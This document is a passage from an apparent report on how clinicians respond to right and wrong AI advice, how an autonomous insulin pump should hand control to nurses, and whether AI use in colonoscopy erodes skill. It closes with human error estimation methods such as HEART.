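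*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports similar behaviour among endoscopists looking for early cancer in the gullet. They disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and the experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI. Experience seems to protect clinicians from bad advice partly because it makes them less willing to take advice at all. A hospital that assigns only its most senior nurses to the pump may therefore get fewer wrong confirmations but more wrong refusals.

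### Why people follow wrong advice

Clinicians who have seen an AI give many right answers come to trust it, which is usually sensible. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment gave the radiologists a reason to trust the eleventh. But the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians' trust fell significantly after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though the AI was performing within its expected range.

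However, trust does not fully explain whether clinicians accept AI advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study from October 2026 in which most participants were nurses, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have found a recommendation plausible, or too much trouble to verify. A survey asking nurses whether they trust the pump would therefore poorly predict how often they confirm its mistakes. The same study contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, so the acceptance rate evidently depends a lot on the people and the task.

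Accepting advice also saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. The task was not clinical, but the finding is relevant to the pump. If confirming a new rate takes one press and rejecting it means filling in a form, the design favours confirmation, and the manufacturer can change that.

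Time pressure has a less predictable effect. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had a time limit for half of the images. The limit did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one under time pressure, their final estimate was further from the truth. Studies outside medicine disagree, and some have found that people rely on automation less when time is short.

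Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number or idea that one has just seen. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. A study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI found a weight of about 0.54, and a related analysis of the pathology experiment found that the AI had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is a sound strategy, but it is a mistake to give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

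Language models may also encourage over-reliance because they write just as smoothly when they are wrong. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". The concern is reasonable, but Sánchez treats it as one that still needs testing. None of the trials described here tested it directly by giving clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in both polished and clumsy prose.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a tendency to follow wrong advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. If that result holds more widely, reminding nurses that the pump is "only a machine" will achieve little, because they might have followed the same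 wrong advice from a colleague.

Clinicians and AI can also make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family physicians and an AI assistant that made its own errors. When the assistant was wrong and the physician could see its suggestion, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases after adjustment, compared with 38.8% when the assistant ran in the background and the physician could not see it. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Without the background condition, however, all of the matching errors would have been attributed to the AI.

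### Where AI advice helps

The best evidence of benefit comes from trials with real patients, in tasks where the AI looks for something specific. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women whose mammograms were read either by two readers, as is standard, or with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured the effect on deaths.

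Early results were less encouraging for diagnosis from a written case, where the clinician has to come up with the possible diagnoses. In a randomised trial from 2024, physicians scored only slightly higher with access to GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%.

Newer models and different arrangements have done better. The 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper includes a randomised study of 101 American general physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. An automated grader scored the 606 plans against specialists' ratings of what should and should not be done. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not (adjusted P < 0.05).

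AI assistance helped general physicians with questions they would normally send to a specialist. The difference was larger between physicians who actually used the AI and those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence because those who chose to use it may have been more skilled or had easier cases. The cases were written outpatient problems, mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the result may not apply to intensive care.

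Physicians who consulted the AI also often omitted its appropriate recommendations from their plans. They sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI as they used it. A safeguard that only made physicians more suspicious of the AI could therefore have made these plans worse.

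### Training clinicians about AI

AI-literacy training is the remedy that hospitals find easiest to adopt. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had received 20 hours of training still lost 14 points when given wrong advice. The trial is often cited as evidence that training fails, but it cannot show how much the training helped, because every physician in it had been trained. Untrained physicians might have lost the same number of points or many more.

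The content of the training probably matters. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice, and a pause for thought whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. This seems more promising than lectures because clinicians would practise the skill they need. For the insulin pump, nurses could rehearse with a false high reading, a missed diagnosis of sepsis and several correct proposals, since an exercise without correct proposals would mainly teach them to reject the AI's advice.

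To find out whether such training works, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to it and measure how they respond to both right and wrong advice, ideally again some months later. The 20-hour course was not tested this way.

### Explanations and cited sources

In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise bad AI advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations themselves contained errors.

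Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap of the areas of an X-ray that an AI had relied on, then the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students looking at images that showed an abnormality. Each participant saw only three of the 21 examinations. The AI was right on 12 of the 21, and most hospitals would not buy one that inaccurate.

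Language models can cite sources, which a clinician can read and check. The most worrying result from Chanda and colleagues is that physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. When the AI was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not. When the AI was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 34.0% if they did not.

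Physicians did not reliably notice when a source covered the right disease and drug but did not establish that the answer was correct. The evidence for this is thin, since one comparison rests on 23 decisions. Physicians also judged for themselves how well the sources supported the answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have rated the sources more generously. A better experiment would vary the quality of the sources independently of whether the answer was right.

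Good sources helped more than they harmed here because the AI was usually right. But an explanation cannot replace independent information. The SHERPA table for the pump lists two proposed remedies for a nurse confirming an unsuitable dosing scale: showing the reason for the change, and requiring a separate glucose test first. If the sensor is faulty, a reason such as "glucose has been above 12 for two hours" will look convincing, and only the test will reveal the error.

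### Confidence signals and accuracy reminders

Another approach is to tell clinicians when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

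In the trial protocol by Qazi and colleagues, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings determined the signal. Red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above this level but below 100%, and green meant that all three were 100% confident. Even a green signal came with a standard safety warning.

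Physicians who saw the reminder and the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence among these studies that changing the display can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the interval is wide, and the true benefit could be too small to matter. This trial and the earlier one used different models and comparisons, so the 7.6-point gain does not show that the signals recover about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

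The published summary does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the colours. It also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so physicians may have rejected some good recommendations because of a red or orange signal. It would be useful to know what they did when the signal was green and the advice was wrong.

Testing with planted errors may also make this remedy look more effective than it is. A language model can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sensible recommendation. But when a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may make the same one, and the signal could then be green despite the mistake. A trial with naturally occurring errors would settle this.

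The equivalent for the insulin pump is a confidence signal that does not depend on the pump's own sensor and software. A second program that read the same faulty sensor would reach the same wrong result and turn the light green. A program that compared the proposed dose with the patient's diagnosis, feed and latest laboratory result might catch the mistake.

It may be possible to reduce physicians' aversion to correct AI answers without affecting over-reliance. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked answers from different AI systems by how much they would rely on them. The over-reliance rate was similar for an agentic AI (23.9%) and a model that only showed its reasoning (27.4%), but the rate of aversion to correct answers was 4.6% for the agentic AI and 52.9% for the other model. The aversion figures rest on five and 37 cases, respectively,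 and ranking answers is not the same as treating patients. Even so, tests of new displays should measure both rates.

### Who gives an opinion first

Many people recommend that clinicians form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which should reduce anchoring. This is why the example requirement had software hide its diagnosis until the clinician had recorded a provisional one. In 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared clinician-first and AI-first orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4.

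One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then entered them into the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

| Condition | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources (95% confidence interval) |
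|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial did not establish that either order was better. The trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. These physicians scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly.

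This result does not refute the case for thinking first. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors. In a trial where the AI is nearly always right, physicians will score better with whichever order makes them follow it more. To find out which order protects patients from bad advice, Everett and colleagues would have needed many more cases in which the AI was wrong.

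Other experiments suggest that recording an opinion first is only a partial safeguard. The dermatology physicians, the pathologists and the doctors examining eardrums all gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, yet some still abandoned correct answers. In the dermatology study, physicians who were initially right gave up their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

Asking the physician first also created a new problem, because the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses and so gave a poor second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The solution is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's diagnoses, even if the physician sees that analysis later.

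Recording a first opinion also makes it possible to see when AI advice does harm. Because one group had written down their answers beforehand, the researchers could see that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's advice and fell in 12 (about 8%). They couldn't make the same count for the physicians who saw the AI's advice first. A hospital could ask nurses to record what they expect before seeing the pump's proposal, but only for a sample of proposals. This would show how often the pump's proposals change their minds for the worse, without adding a step to every proposal.

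### How far these numbers apply on a ward

Nearly all the experiments on wrong advice used written cases or selected images. Participants had no patient to examine, nobody interrupted them, and their mistakes harmed no one. A nurse at the bedside has more information to check the pump against, and may notice that a patient is sweating and confused although the glucose trace looks fine. The nurse also has less time. These two differences have opposite effects on over-reliance, so it is hard to say whether the experiments exaggerate the problem.

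These studies planted errors far more often than a hospital would accept. Qazi and colleagues planted them in half of the cases in both of their trials, and the mammogram study planted them in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. The error rate mainly affects the average results. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points, as the earlier calculation suggested, the average loss is 14 points when half of the recommendations are wrong and about half a point when one in 50 is wrong. A small trial could not detect a loss of half a point, although each wrong recommendation would be just as harmful.

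A high error rate could also make participants suspicious, since they may notice several mistakes within an hour. The experiments would then underestimate how often clinicians follow a wrong recommendation from a reliable system.

Most of the models tested are old by late-2026 standards. The Pakistani training trial used ChatGPT-4o, the trial on the order of opinions used GPT-4, and the dermatology study used Llama-4 Scout, chosen because a hospital could run it on its own computers. Figures for average benefit go out of date quickly as models improve. Those for how people respond to wrong answers may last longer because they also depend on human behaviour, but newer models could make different kinds of mistakes.

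Several important results also come from small groups: 44 physicians in one trial, 27 radiologists in another, and 13 physicians in the simulated consultations. The experiments are least informative about the accident in the opening scene, in which a nurse looks after a patient for hours beside a pump that gives no advice and raises no alarm. Realistic simulations with nurses would resemble that situation more closely.

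### Whether a better AI hides its errors

The first section assumed, with invented numbers, that a more accurate pump would lead the nurse to catch fewer of its errors. There are good reasons to expect this, since a nurse who has seen 500 correct proposals has less reason to check the next one and less practice at finding mistakes. An improved system's remaining errors may also be subtler, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Wu and colleagues add that an incomplete answer from a trusted AI looks the same as a complete one.

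Those who argue that greater AI accuracy makes clinicians less likely to catch an error did not test this claim. The experiments described here cannot show whether it is true, because none varied the AI's accuracy while keeping its errors the same. Comparing studies does not help, because their tasks and participants differ too much.

To test directly whether an AI's error rate affects how often clinicians accept its wrong advice, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases or one that is wrong in 2%, insert the same wrong recommendations into both, and compare how many each group accepts. But at an error rate of 2%, a clinician would have to work through 500 cases to see ten errors, which is weeks of work in most specialties. Hospitals that already record both the AI's output and the clinician's decision might be able to run this test more easily than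 a laboratory could.

The existing figures put a limit on how much harm over-reliance could add. If clinicians accept 35% of an AI's errors, as the dermatology physicians did when they had been right at first, then accepting every error would let through fewer than three times as many. An AI that made a fifth as many errors would still be safer overall, even if clinicians caught none of them. The danger is greater where staff now catch nearly every error. The nurse in the first section caught nine in ten, so accepting every error would let through ten times as many. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a pump's rarest errors could be its worst.

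## Handover, supervision and the loss of skill

An autonomous insulin pump needs a clinician most when it can no longer control the patient's glucose. The pump then has to hand over to a nurse or doctor who may be several beds away, while the glucose keeps changing.

In a successful handover, the pump detects that it is approaching its operating limits and alerts a nurse. The nurse notices the alert, gets to the bedside, works out what is happening and sets a new rate, and the pump stops making its own changes. If the pump doesn't stop, it and the nurse will both be adjusting the insulin, and if any earlier step fails, nobody will be.

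Sujan and colleagues describe handover between clinicians as collaboration and negotiation, not just passing on information. A nurse coming on shift can ask a colleague why the insulin went up at four o'clock, but can get from a pump only the answers its designers planned for. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, guidance from the SAM project, lists four things for designers to decide: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over and how. The entries in this table are illustrations.

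| Decision | Failure | Sign that it is happening | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Pump calls only after it has lost control | Nurses arrive to find glucose already out of range | Call on a forecast, early enough for a slow response |
| To whom | Call goes to a doctor who has left the ward | Requests go unanswered, or somebody else answers them | Address the call to whoever holds the role now, and pass it on if nobody replies |
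| What | Nurse gets a reading but no reason for the call | Nurse searches the pump's history or phones a colleague before acting | Show the reason, recent doses and forecast on one screen |
| How | Alarm sounds like all the others around the bed | Nurses silence it and change nothing | Keep one distinct sound for takeover calls |

Hospitals already use structures such as ISBAR (identification, situation, background, assessment, recommendation) to decide what to pass on. *Assessment of clinical handover among ICU nurses* (Yari, Izadi-Avanji and Sabery, 2026) used ISBAR to assess 370 handovers at an Iranian hospital. A pump's message could follow the same order: "Bed 7, insulin. Glucose 19 and rising after 25 minutes at the maximum rate. Steroid at 14:00. Forecast to reach 22 in half an hour. Needs a doctor's approval for a higher rate; will stay at 4 ml an hour until someone answers." A nurse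 deciding whether to leave another patient needs the last clause to know what the pump will do in the meantime.

The nurse also has to hand control back to the pump. Before the pump resumes control, it should require the nurse to enter anything they did during the takeover that its sensors and the electronic record could have missed, such as giving sugar solution.

### How early the pump has to call

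Suppose the pump forecasts that it will lose control of the glucose in 20 minutes, and calls the nurse at once. On a bad night, the nurse takes 15 minutes to answer, three to understand the case and two to act. That adds up to 20 minutes, so there is no margin. In general:

Warning needed = time to answer + time to understand + time to act + margin

The margin has to cover forecast errors and the time insulin takes to work after the nurse changes the rate. If the team allows ten minutes for both, the pump has to call the nurse 30 minutes ahead.

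Fifteen minutes is the right response time to use because it is slow but realistic, and the patients most at risk are those whose nurse is dealing with an emergency elsewhere. If nurses typically answer in four minutes, a designer who used that figure would conclude that nine minutes' warning was enough before adding a margin, and that 20 minutes was generous.

The earlier the system calls a clinician, the less accurate its forecast is. In this invented example, pumps lose control 50 times in 1,000 patient-days, and the system predicts 45 of these losses however early the warning is.

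| Warning time | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 45 | 45 | 1 in 2 |
| 30 minutes | 45 | 135 | 1 in 4 |
| 45 minutes | 45 | 405 | 1 in 10 |

Even 405 false alerts would take little nursing time, about 20 hours per 1,000 patient-days at three minutes each. The larger problem is that nurses learn not to hurry for an alert that is nearly always false. If a slow response comes to take 30 minutes instead of 15, the 45-minute warning leaves a margin of ten minutes, the same margin the 30-minute warning left with a 15-minute response and a third as many false alerts.

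Moving the alarm is only one way to gain time. The pump could show a silent notice on its screen 45 minutes ahead and sound the alarm at 30 minutes only if the forecast has not improved. Sujan and colleagues call for a "graceful handover" of this sort, with trigger points that suit both human performance and the clinical situation. Calling a second nurse as well could shorten the wait for an answer, and a better display could help whoever responds understand the situation sooner.

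### When nobody answers

The pump described earlier is already giving four millilitres an hour, the most its regime allows, and the patient's glucose is still 25. The pump sends a doctor a request to increase the rate to six, but the doctor is in the operating theatre and doesn't reply.

The pump could raise the rate anyway, stop, or stay at four. Raising the rate would treat a lack of response as approval, which nobody has authorised the pump to do. Stopping would deprive the patient of insulin. Staying at four is the least bad choice, but the glucose is still far too high, so the pump has to keep trying to reach someone. It might alert the bedside nurse immediately, the nurse in charge after five minutes and the on-call doctor after ten. The hospital has to decide who these people are at night.

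A late answer can be dangerous too. If the doctor approves the higher rate 40 minutes later, the glucose may already be falling. The request should expire, and the doctor should then see a new one with the current reading.

When glucose is low, the pump should instead stop the insulin without waiting for approval, so no single setting is safe in both cases. The pump should still alert the nurse, because the insulin already in the patient keeps working.

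Engineers call this kind of predetermined behaviour a fallback mode. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that adjust treatment to a patient's measured condition. According to RegDesk, a company that summarises device regulation, the FDA's definition is that a device enters fallback mode when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The pump in the opening scene detected no fault, so a fallback mode would not have helped that patient.

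Existing devices show how much a good fallback depends on the patient. If a patient who has been breathing with a ventilator's support stops breathing, many ventilators sound an alarm and start delivering set breaths. Automated insulin pumps that people with diabetes wear at home typically return to a preset background rate when they lose the glucose sensor's signal. That works for someone whose background insulin needs are fairly stable, but in sepsis those needs can change within hours, so the preset rate may no longer be right.

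Studies of closed-loop devices provide more evidence on how well the devices control anaesthesia than on how well clinicians take over from them. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* found an automated system no worse than anaesthetists at controlling sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. The system kept all three within target 87% of the time on average. This result does not show how quickly an anaesthetist would notice a failure, or how well they would then manage. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that developers have paid very little attention to switching between automated and manual modes. It suggests automating the switch, which would reduce the anaesthetist's workload but might also remove a moment when the anaesthetist takes stock of the patient.

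### What nurses learn from adjusting the insulin

Situation awareness can fail at three levels: noticing, understanding and anticipating. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, an analysis of incident reports, gives examples of each. In one case, a staff member unfamiliar with a pump's operating mode accidentally gave a bolus, a large dose all at once. All the information was available, but the person misunderstood it. In other cases, staff did not anticipate a patient's deterioration.

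A nurse who controls insulin by hand develops all three levels without trying to. To take a blood sample, the nurse has to stand at the bedside, and may see that the patient is sweating or that the feed has stopped. The nurse sees the trend when writing the result next to earlier ones, and has to predict the effect of the next rate in order to choose it. The autonomous pump takes the samples, records the results and chooses the rate. The nurse can still check the same information, but no longer has a reason to do so every hour.

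Three minutes may be enough for a nurse who has followed the glucose all night, but one who last thought about it six hours ago might need ten. The 30-minute warning would then leave a margin of only three minutes.

Nobody knows how large this effect is on a ward. Anaesthetists have been through a similar change, because computers now record the vital signs they used to write down by hand. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, noted that only a few studies had examined how automated records affect anaesthetists' monitoring.

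Automation also frees attention. A nurse who no longer works out insulin doses may notice a falling blood pressure sooner, and so could understand the patient's overall condition better despite knowing less about their glucose. A reasonable compromise is to automate most of the work but keep one task that brings the nurse to the bedside to think about glucose, such as comparing the pump's target with the patient's condition every four hours.

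Evidence from driving suggests that telling people to stay alert will not be enough. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers received training and specific instruction on the limitations of an autonomous car. Within a week they had come to rely on it and spent most of the journey reading or on their phones.

That result probably carries over to nurses, at least as a warning about relying on instruction. Other parts of the comparison are weaker, and the University of York cautions that clinical systems are not necessarily comparable to aircraft or autonomous vehicles. The drivers neglected their only task, whereas a nurse who leaves a pump unattended to treat another problem is usually doing the right thing. A nurse also usually has minutes to take over, long enough for a well-designed call to help, while a driver may have only seconds but is already in the seat and facing the road.

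### Several pumps and one nurse

If the pumps prove reliable, managers may be tempted to give each nurse more patients. This could work well on most nights, but it becomes difficult when one fault affects many pumps, such as a network failure that cuts them all off from the electronic record.

Suppose six pumps enter fallback mode together, and the nurse spends five minutes at each, three to understand the case and two to act. The nurse reaches the sixth pump after 25 minutes. If that patient needed help within 20 minutes, the nurse arrives too late, despite answering the first call immediately and working without a break. The number of pumps per nurse should therefore depend on how many could enter fallback mode together and who else could help, as well as on the number of calls on an average night.

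Clinicians also have to pick out the pump's calls from every other alarm on the unit. A clinician who hears 1,000 alarms in a 12-hour shift hears one every 43 seconds. Staff can't investigate them all, so they learn which ones they can ignore. Sujan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from industrial control rooms, where engineers assign priorities to alarms so that operators are not overwhelmed. For the insulin pump, it would make sense to base priority on the time left to act rather than on how abnormal the reading is. A glucose of 18 that has been steady for hours can wait a few minutes, but a normal reading of 6 cannot if it is falling fast.

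Shift changes add another handover, in which one nurse has to tell the next what the machine is doing. In *Prospective observational study of handover in a medical ICU* (2013), Mukhopadhyay, Leong and colleagues observed 90 handovers in Singapore. The handovers averaged six and a half minutes and 1.26 distractions, and staff disagreed about which parts mattered most. In that time, a nurse could easily fail to mention a pump that had worked normally all day.

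The incoming nurse needs to know the pump's target, whether it is in automatic or manual mode, when any override expires and whether any request it has sent is still unanswered. An unanswered request is probably the easiest of these to miss. If the pump sends one at 19:50 to a doctor who goes home at 20:00, the night doctor doesn't know about it and the day nurse may assume that someone has dealt with it. The pump can prevent this by resending the request to the night doctor. It can also prompt the incoming nurse to confirm these four items on its screen, as long as the screen shows only those four.

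### Do clinicians lose their skills?

A nurse who answers in time and understands the case must still be able to manage insulin without the pump. The best-known evidence on skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the centres turned the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

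The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The trial's random allocation does not rule out other causes of the decline, because this comparison is between the periods before and after the AI arrived, and other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower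 detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

They also had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they could not check whether busier endoscopists had hurried. The decline was larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern despite the adjustment.

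Lost skill alone is a hard way to explain why doctors found adenomas in fewer colonoscopies with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors could also have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it, though that would be a remarkable loss in three months after 28 years of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would be a change of habit and easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

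In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

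The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary effect could have shown up in the Polish results but faded before the Norwegian measurements. The trial was also too small to rule out a serious decline. The confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

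A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its endoscopists kept working both with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of one centre's endoscopy rooms and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were highly experienced.)

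A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Without AI, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so a difference this large could also mean that the two groups of patients differed despite the matching.

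These studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result suggested, but a temporary decline among people who regularly use AI remains plausible. None of the studies involved nurses. Finding a polyp is mostly a visual skill, whereas a nurse taking over an insulin infusion has to reason about drugs, food and illness. The simulator study of airline pilots may be the better guide for nurses, since it found that cognitive skills had declined more than hand-flying. But pilots have regular checks that most nurses do not.

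### Practising without the AI

After the Polish study, The Decoder reported that experts were calling for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. According to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026), the American hospital system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. There is little evidence yet on whether such measures preserve skills.

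Some skills may not be worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. With the insulin pump, the manual skill still matters as long as a nurse has to take over when the pump fails.

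Nurses would not get enough practice from real takeovers. At the invented rate of 50 losses of control per 1,000 patient-days, a unit that runs these pumps for 3,000 patient-days a year would have 150 takeovers, or fewer than two for each of its 80 nurses. But practising manual control on patients brings back the errors that the pump was meant to prevent. One option is for the nurse to set the infusion rate for a stable patient while the pump monitors glucose and sounds an alarm if the level leaves the safe range. A simulator is better for practising rare emergencies.

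A skill check should cover what the nurse would have to do: choose a safe first rate, recognise a reading that doesn't fit the patient, and notice when the target is wrong. The unit should run the check before the pumps arrive and repeat it every few months. Without the first result, nobody could tell whether a nurse who did badly a year later had lost the skill or never had it.

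## Estimating how often people will fail

A hospital that has finished its SHERPA table has to choose between remedies. Suppose it can pay for an extra nurse at night or for a link that shows laboratory glucose results beside the pump's proposals, but not both. Either would help a nurse avoid confirming an unsuitable change. The hospital can't use the "M, H" that the group wrote beside that error to choose between them.

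Analysts estimate a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a task on one attempt. If nurses confirm 26 of every 100 unsuitable proposals, the HEP for the check is 0.26. The best way to estimate an HEP is to count how often people attempt the task and how often they fail. But a new pump has no record of use, and staff rarely record harmless errors with an old one. When counts are missing, analysts can use two methods from heavy industry that rely on tables and judgement. They use HEART to estimate how often a person fails at a single task, and the dependence rule in THERP to adjust that estimate when something else has already gone wrong.

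Estimating a human error probability (HEP) often isn't worth the time it takes. If pressing the wrong button could kill a patient and moving the button costs little, the manufacturer should move it whatever the HEP. It helps to write down beforehand which results would change the decision. If none would, the group can skip the estimate.

### HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. The analyst picks the closest of nine general types of task, each with a nominal HEP, and then the conditions that make failure more likely, from a list of 38. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it could raise the HEP. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

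HEP = nominal value × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

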